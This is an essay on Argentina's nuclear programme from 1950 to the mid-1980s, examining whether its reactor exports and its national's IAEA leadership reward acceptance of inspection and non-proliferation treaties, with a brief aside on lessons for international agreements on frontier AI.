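# Argentina's nuclear exports and IAEA leadership as rewards for nuclear restraint

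## What Argentina gave up and how a reward can be recognised

Argentina has run a civilian nuclear programme since 1950, when President Juan Perón's government founded the National Atomic Energy Commission (CNEA). For four decades the country developed nuclear technology, some of it usable for weapons, and stayed outside the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons. Between 1991 and 1995 it accepted international inspection of all its nuclear material and joined those treaties.

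Two features of Argentina's position since then need explaining. The first is that it sells research reactors to rich countries, although it is a middle-income country itself. NTI, an American non-profit that tracks weapons programmes, lists Australia and the Netherlands among the buyers, alongside Algeria, Egypt and Peru. The seller is INVAP, a technology company owned by the province of Río Negro. Riva (2026), in a report on Argentina's recent nuclear export accord with Uganda, calls INVAP a leader in its field. The second feature is that an Argentine diplomat, Rafael Grossi, has headed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna body that inspects nuclear programmes, since December 2019. VnExpress' *Tham vọng lãnh đạo Liên Hợp Quốc của người đứng đầu* (2026) covers his bid to become Secretary-General of the United Nations.

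Argentina's nuclear exports and its IAEA leadership could both be rewards for restraint, meaning its acceptance of binding limits and inspection on a technology it could develop. Merke, in *Argentina in a Changing Nuclear Order*, comes close to this view. He argues that Argentina found it beneficial to take part in the international arrangements, because doing so makes its intentions less uncertain to others and gives its nuclear industry quick access to resources. He compares the global rules, which Argentina adopted in the 1990s, to software, and the technology, which it turned to ten years later, to hardware. Costa, who traced Argentine and Brazilian nuclear diplomacy from 1995 to 2008, likewise treats treaty membership as part of a turn towards credibility and commercial integration. A simpler explanation is that Argentina sells reactors because it has spent decades learning to build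 them. When Apud (2026) writes of the sector's international prestige in *Cambios oportunos en el sector nuclear*, he counts 76 years of activity, starting in 1950 rather than when Argentina joined the treaties.

The case is also relevant to artificial intelligence. A future agreement might involve some states giving up frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the computing needed to train them. Its designers would want to know whether recognition for other AI work, such as testing or verification, can make that sacrifice acceptable and lasting.

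### Reactors, fuel and bombs

A research reactor is a small reactor used to produce neutrons rather than electricity. The neutrons are released when uranium atoms split in the core. Physicists use neutron beams to study the structure of materials, and nuclear agencies train their staff on the reactors. Operators also use the neutrons to make radioactive isotopes for medicine, including molybdenum-99, which decays into the isotope that hospitals use most in diagnostic scans. Argentina sells isotopes as well as reactors. In 2016, Merke ranked it the third-largest supplier of cobalt-60, a radiation source for treating cancer and sterilising medical equipment.

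Research reactors are far too small to power a city, but selling them is still sensitive. Many older ones ran on fuel that could have been used in a bomb, and any reactor that contains uranium makes some plutonium. A buyer therefore gains skills and sometimes materials that other governments will want to monitor, so the seller's own record also matters to the sale.

The fuel cycle is the chain of steps from mining uranium to handling spent fuel, and two of those steps can yield bomb material. One is enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium is only about 0.7% uranium-235, and almost all the rest is uranium-238. CAREM, Argentina's design for a small power reactor, needs fuel with 3.4% uranium-235, according to Merke, while a bomb typically needs about 90%. The gap is smaller than it looks because enrichment works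 by removing uranium-238. Natural uranium has about 138 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. That number falls to about 28 at 3.4% enrichment, to four at 20%, the line between low-enriched uranium (LEU) and highly enriched uranium (HEU), and to roughly a ninth of one at 90%. A plant that makes power-reactor fuel has thus already removed about 110 of the 138 atoms, and its operators could remove most of the rest by rearranging the equipment or feeding the product through again.

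Reprocessing is the other sensitive step. Some of the uranium-238 in a working reactor absorbs neutrons and becomes plutonium. A reprocessing plant dissolves the spent fuel in acid and chemically separates the plutonium, which can then be used in new fuel or a weapon. Outsiders can't tell what an owner wants either kind of plant for just from its existence, so they have to judge from what the owner says or send someone to look.

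### Inspectors, treaties and suppliers

Safeguards are the system of accounting and inspection that checks whether nuclear material has been diverted to weapons. The operator of a plant records how much uranium and plutonium enters, leaves and remains. Inspectors check these records against the material itself by counting and weighing items and taking samples. They also fix seals to containers and leave cameras running between visits. Safeguards may cover a single plant, often because a foreign supplier made them a condition of sale, or all of a state's nuclear material, which is called full-scope safeguards. The Additional Protocol, a later and voluntary agreement, gives inspectors wider access so that they can search for undeclared activities.

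The IAEA, founded in 1957, applies safeguards and promotes peaceful nuclear uses. Its Director General runs the inspectorate and reports to a board of 35 member states, but does not decide which countries may have which nuclear technology. The board also appoints the Director General. After it appointed Grossi, the full membership approved the appointment by acclamation, according to the IAEA.

The obligation to admit inspectors comes from treaties. Under the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), five states that had already tested nuclear weapons are recognised as nuclear powers and promise to pursue disarmament. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear explosives and accepts full-scope safeguards, and all members keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy. Argentine governments objected for decades to this division into two classes. Merke quotes Argentina's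 ambassador to the United Nations, José María Ruda, calling it the "disarmament of the disarmed".

The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which Latin American states concluded in Mexico in 1967, bans nuclear weapons from their region. It gives none of them special status, and Argentina said it supported the treaty's principles but declined to ratify it. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) is a group of exporting states, not a treaty body. Its members agree on common conditions for nuclear sales and apply them through their own licensing. These conditions limit what countries outside the group can buy. Members help write the conditions, and a country's membership gives other exporters some assurance about how it sells.

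### What Argentina gave up

*The So-Called Proliferator That Wasn't* (Carasales, 1999) is the best inside account of the change. Julio Carasales, a retired ambassador who dealt with nuclear affairs for about twenty years, wrote it to defend his country's record, and his judgements of motive need to be read with that in mind. But he is precise about what Argentina refused before 1990 and what it later accepted.

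Argentina gave up its freedom from full inspection. It had accepted safeguards on installations that it planned or built with foreign help, which for a long time included the most important ones, but refused them on those it built alone. In Merke's account, these came to include both enrichment and reprocessing plants. This freedom helped Argentina bargain with suppliers. CNEA officials told Carasales that when a supplier government hesitated over an export, Argentina would say that IAEA inspectors could monitor the result if the sale was approved. If it was refused, Argentina would develop the same technology at greater cost, without any inspectors. Carasales says this often worked, though he could not identify particular deals because nobody had spoken of it in public. A country already under full-scope safeguards cannot make this offer. Officials also feared that foreign inspectors would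 take commercial secrets.

That freedom ended with an agreement that Argentina signed on 13 December 1991 with Brazil, the IAEA and ABACC, the agency through which Argentina and Brazil inspect each other. According to NTI's summary, the two states accept safeguards on all nuclear activities in their territory or anywhere under their control. The agreement took effect on 4 March 1994.

Argentina also dropped its claim to "peaceful" nuclear explosions. Engineers in several countries once hoped to use nuclear charges for large excavations, such as canals, and Article 18 of the Treaty of Tlatelolco allows explosions for peaceful purposes under certain conditions. Aja Espil, in *Argentina*, records that the country reserved this right, and that some Argentines wanted an inspection agreement that accommodated it before they would ratify the treaty. But a nuclear device for digging a canal is in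 practice a bomb, so several nuclear powers read Article 18 as barring such explosions until somebody could tell the two technologies apart. Argentina and Brazil rejected this reading for 25 years, then adopted it in a bilateral treaty of 18 July 1991. According to NEI Magazine, a nuclear industry journal, both countries agreed not to test, use, make or acquire any nuclear explosive device.

Argentina lost almost no engineering opportunity by giving up its claim to peaceful nuclear explosions. Carasales knew of no project for one, "not even a serious idea". He thinks the claim probably mattered because Argentina wanted to be able to respond in kind if Brazil ever tested a device.

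The largest thing Argentina gave up was the option of a bomb. It is disputed whether any Argentine government meant to use that option. Wisconsin Project's *Keeping the Lid on Nuclear Arms* stresses that Argentina secretly built an enrichment plant suitable for a weapons programme, and Los Alamos National Laboratory included the country in a series of workshops on states that had chosen to "rollback" their pursuit of nuclear arms. Carasales replies that there was no programme to cancel, and no document has shown that there was one. Yet he concedes that Argentina would have felt obliged to follow a Brazilian explosion, and he is certain that any such option had disappeared by the early 1990s. Argentina lost the option of building a bomb legally and unobserved. Its engineers still knew how to enrich uranium, and the NPT, which Argentina joined on 10 February 1995, lets a member withdraw on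 three months' notice. But a government that wanted a bomb would now have to break or leave several agreements while inspectors were in its plants.

Argentina gave up nothing else. It kept its power stations, its research reactors, its right to export and its enrichment technology, and in 2010 it reactivated the enrichment plant that had caused so much suspicion, this time under safeguards. The preamble of the four-party agreement, in ABACC's *Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil*, refers to the parties' "inalienable right" to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The settlement also did not include the Additional Protocol, which the IAEA introduced only in 1997. Merke found Argentina still reluctant to sign it in 2016, because it objected to further burdens on states without nuclear weapons while the five recognised powers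 kept theirs. Argentina therefore exchanged secrecy and the possibility of military use for acceptance, but kept the technology. A state that had to dismantle its enrichment plant would give up much more.

### How to recognise a reward

A status substitute is a recognised role or achievement that gives a state standing in place of a capability it has given up. *Status Seekers* (2010), by the political scientists Deborah Welch Larson and Alexei Shevchenko, describes a similar idea called social creativity, in which a state that does not match the leading powers in the areas where they excel seeks distinction in a different one.

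There is little doubt that nuclear technology carried status in South America. Januário, in *A plea from South America for diverse perspectives on nuclear politics*, calls it a "passport to the big boys' club of international politics", and Carasales describes a public that took each advance as proof of the nation's intellectual gifts. But the public he describes was proud of mastering the technology, which Argentina kept, and he reports no public demand for a bomb. Reactor exports might therefore have continued an old source of pride rather than replaced something Argentina gave up. Three tests help to distinguish these possibilities.

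To count as a reward, a benefit must come after the commitment. A reactor sale agreed in 1985, for example, cannot be a reward for joining a treaty in 1995. This test is harder to apply to Argentina's entry into the NSG in 1994, because Argentina made its commitments in stages from July 1991 to February 1995. A long delay also makes a reward harder to identify. Grossi became head of the IAEA almost 25 years after Argentina joined the NPT, and many other events in between could have led to his appointment.

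The test of dependence is whether the benefit would have come without the commitment. We cannot know whether Australia would have bought a reactor from a country that refused full inspection, so the evidence has to come from buyers' laws and stated conditions, from the people who took the decisions, and from comparison with similar states. Brazil, the natural comparison, accepted the same inspections at the same time and has not become a comparable exporter of reactors. This suggests that restraint alone does not produce the sales, though it may still be a condition for them. Argentina also made other concessions in the same years. It scrapped the Cóndor II ballistic missile under American pressure, as NTI notes, and sent a ship to the Gulf War. Any favour that Washington showed afterwards may have been a reward for those acts and not the nuclear ones. The hopes of the time are also weak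 evidence. Argentine officials expected their new commitments to bring considerable foreign help with technology, but by 1999 Carasales thought that expectation had been too optimistic.

Satisfaction means that the benefit reduced demand for the restricted capability. One sign would be a fall in public support for keeping a nuclear option after Argentina's export successes. In May 1996, fifteen months after Argentina joined the NPT, Carasales commissioned a poll of more than 1,000 people in and around Buenos Aires. Of these, 40% agreed with closing the option, 38% thought Argentina should have kept its freedom of action, and 9% thought it should have built weapons. Support for keeping the option was stronger among the young and the most educated. Carasales distrusted the result, and a single poll of one metropolitan area cannot show whether demand was rising or falling. It does provide a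 baseline, which is surprisingly high for a country where, by his account, no political party had ever proposed a bomb.

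## 1950–1983: a nuclear industry built outside the treaties

Perón's government set up CNEA in 1950 largely to administer the work of Ronald Richter, an Austrian physicist who had won the president's confidence. Richter said he could produce energy by nuclear fusion, and the government built him a laboratory on an island in a lake near Bariloche, in Patagonia. In March 1951 Perón announced that the method worked. Argentine scientists inspected the laboratory the next year and found that the method did not work, and the project closed.

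In 1951 the government created a second nuclear body to train Argentine scientists, and after Richter's failure it moved control of nuclear work from the army to the navy. The new body gave its first course on reactors in 1953. In 1955 CNEA and the University of Cuyo opened a physics institute in Bariloche, now the Balseiro Institute, which became the main school for the country's nuclear physicists. Argentina also joined Atoms for Peace, the American programme that offered nuclear technology to friendly countries, and the United States agreed to supply enriched uranium for research reactors.

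CNEA then decided to build its first reactor instead of buying one. *De "átomos para la paz" a los reactores de potencia* (Hurtado de Mendoza, 2005) describes how CNEA's president, the naval officer Oscar Quihillalt, obtained drawings of the Argonaut, a small teaching reactor that Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago had just developed. Argentine workshops made the reactor and its fuel from these drawings, and 32 local firms took part. The reactor, RA-1, first sustained a chain reaction on 17 January 1958. Soon afterwards CNEA sold its method of making the fuel to a German company, Degussa-Leybold. This was Argentina's first export of nuclear technology, 33 years before the country agreed to full inspection.

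Argentina designed the next reactors itself, using each to prepare for a larger one. CNEA used RA-0, finished in 1960, to test improvements to RA-1. RA-2, finished in 1966, was a low-power mock-up for testing how to arrange the core of RA-3, a 5-megawatt reactor that CNEA inaugurated in December 1967 to make medical isotopes. Argentine firms made all of RA-3's components, including 90% of the electronics. CNEA also made the fuel, but ten years into Argentina's programme of technological independence, the country's best reactor still depended on bomb-grade uranium, enriched to 90%, that the United States donated.

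### How CNEA survived the coups

The armed forces overthrew Argentine governments in 1955, 1962, 1966 and 1976. Quihillalt ran CNEA from 1955 to 1973 with one short break, under eight presidents. In July 1966 police beat professors and students in the universities, and many scientists left the country, but CNEA escaped direct attack.

Naval officers headed CNEA from 1952 to 1983, which protected it under military governments. Carasales denies that this made it an arm of the navy. He points out that CNEA reported to the president, that civilian scientists sat on its board, and that the armed forces, unlike Brazil's, had no nuclear programmes of their own. His CNEA informants recalled only one naval project, an unfinished small reactor that might have powered a submarine. They had an interest in playing down the navy's role, but the civilian character of the staff is not in doubt.

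CNEA's programme could also appeal to both civilian governments that wanted industry and generals who wanted national strength. Hurtado (2012), in *Cultura tecnológico-política sectorial en contexto semiperiférico*, identifies three aims that CNEA's leaders had settled on by the mid-1960s: technological autonomy, a national nuclear industry and regional leadership. Jorge Sabato, a self-taught metallurgist who ran CNEA's metallurgy division, did most to connect the first two. In 1961 he helped found a service through which private metal firms could bring technical problems to CNEA, and by 1964 it had received 280 enquiries.

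CNEA's protection had limits. President Arturo Frondizi declared nuclear work a high national interest in 1960 but cut CNEA's budget almost in half. The dictatorship of 1976–1983 spent more on nuclear power than any earlier government, but its security forces kidnapped 25 CNEA staff members, 15 of whom are still missing. More than 200 others lost their jobs.

### Atucha and the choice of natural uranium

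CNEA carried out the feasibility study for its first power station with its own staff but sought outside help to build it. By July 1967 it had 17 offers from American, Canadian, French and German companies. Its managers already preferred a reactor fuelled with natural uranium, but kept this secret so that sellers of other types would go on competing.

Most power reactors use ordinary water to slow down neutrons, but the water also absorbs some of them, so the fuel must be enriched in uranium-235. Heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms carry an extra neutron, absorbs far fewer, so a reactor that uses it can run on natural uranium. Argentina had its own uranium mines, while the United States was the only available seller of enriched uranium. Argentina would still need to import heavy water, but mostly once, to fill the reactor, whereas it would need fuel for decades.

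The German company Siemens won the contract for Atucha I by offering to finance the whole cost, including the part that Argentina would spend at home. The offer carried some risk, because Siemens had built only a 50-megawatt prototype of this type of reactor and Atucha I would produce more than 300 megawatts. CNEA insisted on access to every part of the design and had 16 technicians working at Siemens in 1970. Local firms supplied about 40% of the plant, which began operating in March 1974 as the first nuclear power station in Latin America. Luiz Felipe Lampreia, a Brazilian diplomat, later recalled that by the early 1970s people in his country felt Argentina was ahead.

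Argentina's choice of a natural-uranium reactor later made other governments suspicious, because such a reactor produces about twice as much plutonium as an enriched-uranium reactor for the same amount of power. CNEA's staff association listed this as an advantage in 1972, because it expected plutonium to become the fuel of the future. Outsiders who thought Argentina had deliberately chosen a reactor that made more plutonium were therefore partly right.

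### Refusing the treaties

The United Nations General Assembly endorsed the NPT by 95 votes to four in 1968, a few months after Siemens won the contract. Argentina was one of 21 states that abstained. Ruda's central objection was economic, although his phrase about disarming the disarmed became famous. He told the Assembly that the treaty could become the legal basis for an already growing technological dependence. He also dismissed the nuclear powers' promise to negotiate disarmament as a statement of good wishes.

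CNEA's president, Quihillalt, thought that rejecting the NPT would endanger the nuclear programme. He tried to persuade the military ruler, General Juan Carlos Onganía, and the foreign minister to join, but they refused. This episode, which Hurtado de Mendoza takes from the research of the political scientist Jacques Hymans, counts against the view that CNEA wanted to stay outside the treaty to build a bomb. The IAEA's board had also elected Quihillalt as its chairman for 1968, so an Argentine held a leading post at the agency 27 years before Argentina joined the NPT.

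Argentina signed the Treaty of Tlatelolco on 27 September 1967, but attached a declaration that the treaty allowed peaceful explosions even with devices similar to nuclear weapons. This claim was less unusual then than it sounds now, because the United States had its own peaceful explosions programme, Plowshare, and the head of its Atomic Energy Commission wanted to offer such explosions to other countries. Ratification then stalled because the IAEA proposed the inspection terms it used for NPT members. Those terms ruled out explosions of any kind, a ban Argentina had already rejected in the NPT.

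By refusing full-scope safeguards, Argentina kept the bargaining tactic that Carasales describes, which was to threaten to build, without inspectors, whatever a supplier refused to sell. The threat worked only if suppliers believed that CNEA could carry it out. RA-3 and the fuel that CNEA made for it gave suppliers some reason to believe this.

### India's test and the new restrictions

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a Canadian-designed reactor that used American heavy water, both supplied for peaceful purposes. Argentina had announced a nuclear cooperation agreement with India shortly before. Like India, it had chosen natural uranium and stayed out of the NPT. Mario Báncora, who headed CNEA's reactor division, said that all the Indian bomb did for Argentina was "complicate our lives terribly".

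Canada was the first supplier to change its terms. In December 1973 a Canadian-Italian consortium had contracted to build Argentina's second nuclear power station, Embalse, and to hand over the complete technology. After the test, Canada demanded stricter safeguards. Argentina promised in September 1974 not to use Canadian technology or material for any explosive, but Canada still withdrew from the technology transfer, according to *Nuclear Development and the Shaping of an Independent Argentine Foreign Policy, 1950-1990* (Sheinin, 2005). Meanwhile, the main exporters began meeting secretly in London, in the group that became the NSG, and agreed on common restrictions in 1977. In March 1978 President Jimmy Carter signed a law requiring full-scope safeguards in any country that received American nuclear fuel or technology.

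Argentina's government was determined to expand the nuclear programme despite these restrictions. The junta that took power in March 1976 put Carlos Castro Madero, a naval officer with a doctorate in physics, in charge of CNEA, and he announced investments of about $5.5 billion over ten years. A 1979 decree provided for four more power reactors and a heavy water plant. Castro Madero wanted Argentina to control the whole fuel cycle so that no foreign government could stop the programme by withholding something it needed.

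INVAP (short for *investigaciones aplicadas*, or applied research) was founded in late 1976 as an offshoot of CNEA's research centre in Bariloche. CNEA opened a degree course in nuclear engineering in 1977, and INVAP's first reactor, the half-megawatt RA-6, was one on which these students could train. INVAP completed it in 1982, gaining experience of a whole reactor project before it looked for customers abroad.

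### The Peruvian reactors

Argentina sold its first reactors through CNEA, not INVAP, to Peru, a neighbour with few alternatives. Peru had reorganised its nuclear institute, IPEN, in 1975 and wanted a national research centre. *El "Proyecto Perú"* (Radicella, 2009) describes the project from inside CNEA. IPEN's president visited in December 1975. In July 1976 CNEA first offered a centre with a 5-megawatt reactor, which the Peruvians found too limited. CNEA then worked with three Argentine engineering firms on a complete centre around a 10-megawatt reactor, twice the power of anything it had built at home, and presented the proposal in March 1977. The two sides signed on 5 November 1977.

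Argentina gave Peru generous terms. Its National Development Bank lent the full cost of everything that came from Argentina or third countries, and 70% of the cost of what came from Peru. The whole centre cost about $106 million at 1983 values. CNEA also undertook to involve Peruvians at every stage and to help train 150 people to run the centre, with 300 person-months of instruction in Argentina and 1,200 in Peru. This was closer to foreign aid than to an ordinary sale, and its political purpose was clear. Sheinin thinks the deal probably gave Argentina more immediate and far-reaching influence in a neighbouring country than anything else it tried during the Cold War. The deal is weak evidence of whether Argentina could compete with established sellers for a buyer with money to spend.

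Peru first received RP-0, a training reactor with a power of about one watt, enough to teach students how a chain reaction behaves but not to make isotopes. CNEA built it in 14 months, and the two countries inaugurated it on 26 July 1978. That date comes from Radicella, who worked on Argentina's export agreements. Sheinin puts the reactor's start in 1979.

The large reactor, RP-10, took ten years longer. IPEN chose a site at Huarangal, 42 kilometres north of Lima, from 16 candidates, and Peruvian companies began construction in 1981. The site needed 12 kilometres of new road and 14 kilometres of power line. The centre at Huarangal also has a plant for making isotopes and laboratories for Peru's radiation safety authority. The centre opened on 19 December 1988. The trade journal Nuclear Engineering International says INVAP helped design both reactors, but INVAP says that CNEA designed and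 built RP-10.

Peru agreed to inspection of what it bought, and in May 1978 it signed a four-party agreement with Argentina, the United States and the IAEA in connection with RP-0. Carasales says that Argentina followed the same export rules from the beginning. Buyers had to accept IAEA safeguards on everything Argentina supplied, use it only for peaceful purposes, and get Argentina's consent before passing it on. This matched the rule Argentina accepted for its own imports. It also means that Argentina was already exporting responsibly before it joined the treaties.

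Argentina could not produce the 20% enriched uranium that both Peruvian reactors used. Hurtado reports that the United States reacted to the 1977 contract by refusing to supply the enriched uranium from which CNEA was to make RP-10's fuel. *Diseño y especificación básicos de los combustibles para el reactor RP-10*, by Nassini, Tiebas and other CNEA engineers, says that CNEA could not obtain the uranium for the first core because of "known difficulties", so IPEN ordered the fuel from a foreign company.

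Argentina's reactor exports cannot have begun as a reward for restraint, since it signed the Peruvian contract 14 years before it accepted full inspection and opened the centre three years before. CNEA was able to sell the reactor despite Washington's disapproval, but it lost the order for the fuel because Argentina had stayed outside the treaties.

### Pilcaniyeu

Castro Madero decided to address the fuel problem by enriching uranium in Argentina. Roberto Ornstein, who ran CNEA's international relations from 1979, later said the decision was a consequence of Carter's policy. CNEA's leaders first proposed a remote test laboratory to Castro Madero in June 1978, three months after Carter signed the new law. CNEA gave the work to INVAP, which built the plant in secret near Pilcaniyeu, a village on the Patagonian steppe east of Bariloche.

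INVAP used gaseous diffusion, the method of the first American plants. Pumps force uranium hexafluoride, a gas made from uranium and fluorine, against a membrane with microscopic holes. Molecules that contain uranium-235 are about 0.9% lighter than those with uranium-238. At the same temperature they move about 0.43% faster, so they pass through the holes slightly more often. Even an ideal membrane multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by only about 1.0043, so a plant has to send the gas through many membranes in a row. With ideal membranes, it would take about 370 steps to get from natural uranium to the 3.4% that a small power reactor needs, about 830 to reach 20% and about 1,670 to reach 90%. Real plants need more steps because their membranes separate the molecules less effectively.

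The membranes were the hardest part, since uranium hexafluoride corrodes most materials and the United States kept its own solution secret. In February 1981, INVAP's engineers enriched a one-gram sample with a chain of 20 steps. Twenty ideal steps would raise the uranium-235 content of natural uranium from 0.71% to about 0.77%. The test proved that Argentina had a working membrane, but the uranium was not enriched enough to be useful in a reactor, let alone a weapon.

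By late 1983 the military government was leaving power, after losing the Falklands War to Britain and with inflation at about 400% a year. Raúl Alfonsín, who had won the presidential election in October, learned of the enrichment plant and asked the government to reveal it before he took office. Castro Madero announced on 18 November that Argentina had mastered enrichment. Hurtado puts the cost at $62.5 million, about a twentieth of the $1.3 billion contract for the country's third power station. The news surprised American intelligence. It also completed the bargaining tactic, since Argentina had now built, with no inspectors present, what a supplier had refused to sell it.

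### Did Argentina want a bomb?

For many people abroad, Pilcaniyeu confirmed their belief that Argentina wanted a bomb. Americas Quarterly's *The Long View* (2015) quotes a US National Intelligence Estimate from September 1982, three months after the Falklands defeat, which warned that a nuclear device in one of the two rivals would upset "security relationships" across the region and could push the other to seek weapons quickly. Argentina had refused every treaty that would have bound it, chosen reactors that made plenty of plutonium and announced work on a reprocessing plant. By 1983 it had also hidden an enrichment plant for five years. All of this was consistent with wanting either a bomb or a fuel supply that nobody could cut off.

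Some of the evidence behind the suspicion was poor. Hurtado (2015), in *Semi-periphery and capital-intensive advanced technologies*, traces one number through the literature. The 1972 yearbook of SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, put Argentina's annual plutonium production at about 200 kilograms, although the only power reactor that could have made it was still under construction. By 1984 a writer in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* was citing this number when discussing the capacity of Argentina's reprocessing laboratory, where CNEA had separated less than half a gram.

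Hymans also found that John Redick, an American specialist on the region, had altered a quotation. Sabato had written that atomic energy commissions in general were responsible for nuclear energy "for peaceful or for warlike purposes". Redick changed the plural to a singular, so that Sabato appeared to be describing CNEA. Another American author claimed that France declined to sell Argentina a power reactor in the 1960s because of fears about weapons, but Hymans found French documents showing that the reason was France's inability to offer the loan Argentina wanted.

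Correcting these mistakes does not settle what Argentine leaders intended. Carasales argues that Argentina never had a weapons programme because there was no order to build a weapon. *Argentina and the Bomb* (2000), a reply in the journal that published him, accepts that no such decree existed but says this inference "stretches credulity". That objection has some force, because a dictatorship can start secret work without a decree.

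CNEA's facilities are better evidence than its documents. A bomb needs roughly five to ten kilograms of plutonium. Nearly all of Argentina's plutonium was in spent fuel from Atucha, where IAEA inspectors could account for it, and the larger reprocessing plant was unfinished. Jorge Cosentino, who ran Atucha, said in 1974 that the station's plutonium had the wrong composition for weapons, and that to correct this he would have to change fuel elements every hour instead of every day. But plutonium from power reactors can be used in a bomb, though with more difficulty, and Atucha could change fuel without shutting down. Inspectors would, however, have noticed more frequent refuelling. Pilcaniyeu had no inspectors, but in 1983 it was still far from producing highly enriched uranium. These facts are strong evidence against an advanced weapons programme, but they do not rule out a wish to shorten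 the time needed to build a weapon.

The most plausible version of that wish is the one Carasales himself suggested, an unspoken hedge against Brazil. General Juan Guglialmelli, who edited an influential strategy journal, published articles in 1974, 1975 and 1982 on whether Brazil might build a bomb. The two countries were also in a bitter dispute over hydroelectric dams on the Paraná River, and in 1975 Brazil ordered enrichment and reprocessing technology from West Germany.

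Yet the people who ran Argentina's programme did not behave as if they expected a nuclear arms race. In June 1974, a month after India's test, Cosentino showed a delegation from Brazil's Superior War College around Atucha, explained how the station handled its plutonium and invited Brazilian technicians to learn whatever they wished there. More exchanges followed while the dispute over the dams was at its worst. Carter's policy brought the two countries closer, since both were now short of fuel and under suspicion. One Brazilian diplomat remembered them sitting side by side on "the defendants' bench". In May 1980, seven months after settling the dams dispute, the two military governments signed an agreement on nuclear cooperation. It contained no promise to forgo weapons and no inspections, and both governments had secret enrichment projects under way at the time. The two countries were rivals,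 but mainly for the prestige of being first with a power station or a fuel plant. If there was a hedge, it seems to have consisted of keeping the option to build weapons without working towards them.

Hymans (2009), in *Argentina's nuclear ambition*, attributes this combination to how Argentina's leaders saw their nation. In his account, the leaders who want nuclear weapons are those who are both proud of their nation and afraid of a particular enemy. Leaders who are proud but not afraid want advanced technology and resent being told what they may do with it, but have no use for a weapon. He places Argentina's leaders in this second group, and so disagrees with what he describes as the conventional view, that Argentina's search for autonomy and resistance to the treaties reveal a desire for the bomb.

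This fits CNEA's record well. It explains why governments that agreed on little else defended the same nuclear policy, and why the engineers resisted inspection so stubbornly but worried so little about Brazil. It fits the generals less well. The junta came close to war with Chile in 1978 and went to war with Britain in 1982, and Carasales concedes that the defeat made some Argentines wish for the bomb. It is not clear that the generals felt secure, and their restraint may have owed something to cost, or to the people running the nuclear programme, who had other plans for it.

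Hurtado argues that the established suppliers used the fear of proliferation to protect their market from countries like Argentina, which were starting to make and export what they had previously bought. Several of the suppliers kept selling to the dictatorship, which supports his view. In 1979 a German company won the contract for the third power station and a Swiss company won the contract for the heavy-water plant. Argentina was also becoming a competitor, and by 1983 observers ranked it third in the world as a source of nuclear assistance to developing countries.

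A government worried about proliferation and one protecting its exporters would behave in almost the same way. Both would first restrict enrichment and reprocessing, because those steps lead to a bomb and also make a customer independent. Hurtado shows that the experts were careless and that the restrictions suited the sellers, but not that officials in Washington disbelieved their own warnings. Soviet policy is also a problem for his argument, because Moscow had little reason to protect American companies. When CNEA officials went to the Soviet Union in March 1980 to buy highly enriched uranium for isotope production, Soviet officials told them that closer nuclear ties would depend on Argentina's joining the NPT.

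RP-10 is the best test of his argument. Fear of a Peruvian bomb cannot explain why the United States withheld the uranium, because Peru had belonged to the NPT since 1970 and was already open to full inspection, and fuel enriched to 20% is a poor starting point for a weapon. Commercial jealousy might explain it, but so might Washington's simpler aim of getting Argentina to accept full-scope safeguards, since an export contract that depended on American uranium gave Washington leverage. In the short run the pressure had the opposite effect, because it gave CNEA a reason to build Pilcaniyeu.

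## 1983–1995: inspection, treaty membership and the reasons for accepting them

When Raúl Alfonsín became president in December 1983, he replaced the nuclear programme's leadership but kept its policy towards the treaties. Castro Madero resigned, and the engineer Alberto Costantini became CNEA's first civilian president. Blinder and Hurtado (2019), in *Elementos históricos para entender la geopolítica de la tecnología nuclear en Argentina*, describe the mistrust that followed. Some senior officials, including the foreign minister, Dante Caputo, saw the programme as a sinister creation of the dictatorship. Caputo and two colleagues went to examine CNEA's work, and a physicist at Bariloche later complained that they had come looking for where the physicists were supposedly making the bomb.

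American officials hoped that an elected government would accept the treaties. One of them, Lowell Kilday, visited in March 1984 to urge Argentina to ratify the Treaty of Tlatelolco and join the NPT. Former president Jimmy Carter also urged it to join the NPT that October, and said on leaving that this was the only matter on which he and Alfonsín had disagreed. Alfonsín governed for five and a half years without accepting any new inspections, so the return of democracy cannot by itself explain why Argentina later accepted them.

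### Cooperation without inspection

Alfonsín wanted better relations with Brazil, and the two military governments' May 1980 agreement gave him a little to build on. Dunlap (2017), in *Parallel Power Play*, follows four projects under it. CNEA lent Brazil natural uranium, with interest paid in uranium, and a Brazilian state company made the lower part of the pressure vessel for Atucha II, Argentina's third nuclear power station. The other two failed. Argentina's method of extracting uranium did not work on Brazilian ore, and a sale of metal tubes for reactor fuel fell through because the Brazilian negotiators had apparently forgotten that a different state company ran the reactor.

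Inspection first came up in February 1985, when Alfonsín met Brazil's president-elect, Tancredo Neves, and the two promised to work towards it. Neves died before he could take office, and his successor, José Sarney, wanted a looser arrangement. Argentine officials had doubts too, and a foreign ministry memorandum of May 1985 advised against copying the IAEA's system because regular inspections would be expensive and expose industrial secrets. On 30 November 1985 Alfonsín and Sarney met at Foz do Iguaçu, on the border, and declared that both programmes were peaceful. They set up a joint working group of diplomats and nuclear officials but did not agree to inspections.

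Argentina and Brazil relied on visits to each other's nuclear sites. In December 1986 Brazil showed Argentine officials a laboratory in São Paulo where its navy had secretly studied enrichment and reprocessing. Sarney visited the enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in July 1987. Two months later he wrote to Alfonsín before announcing that Brazil could also enrich uranium, just as Argentina had told Brazil in advance of its own announcement in 1983. Alfonsín visited a Brazilian enrichment site in April 1988, and Sarney went to Argentina's unfinished reprocessing plant at Ezeiza that November. Visitors learn a good deal on such tours, but the host decides what to show and nobody measures anything. Neither country could insist on another visit, as Carasales notes.

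*The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina* (Spektor, 2015) found that the people involved in these steps wanted to resist the international rules rather than begin accepting them. Spektor and a colleague brought former negotiators from both countries together for three days and showed them declassified documents. Cooperation had begun under the generals, who thought that a common front would protect both programmes from foreign pressure. Diplomats on both sides believed that if the two countries looked friendly, other governments would press them less to join the NPT.

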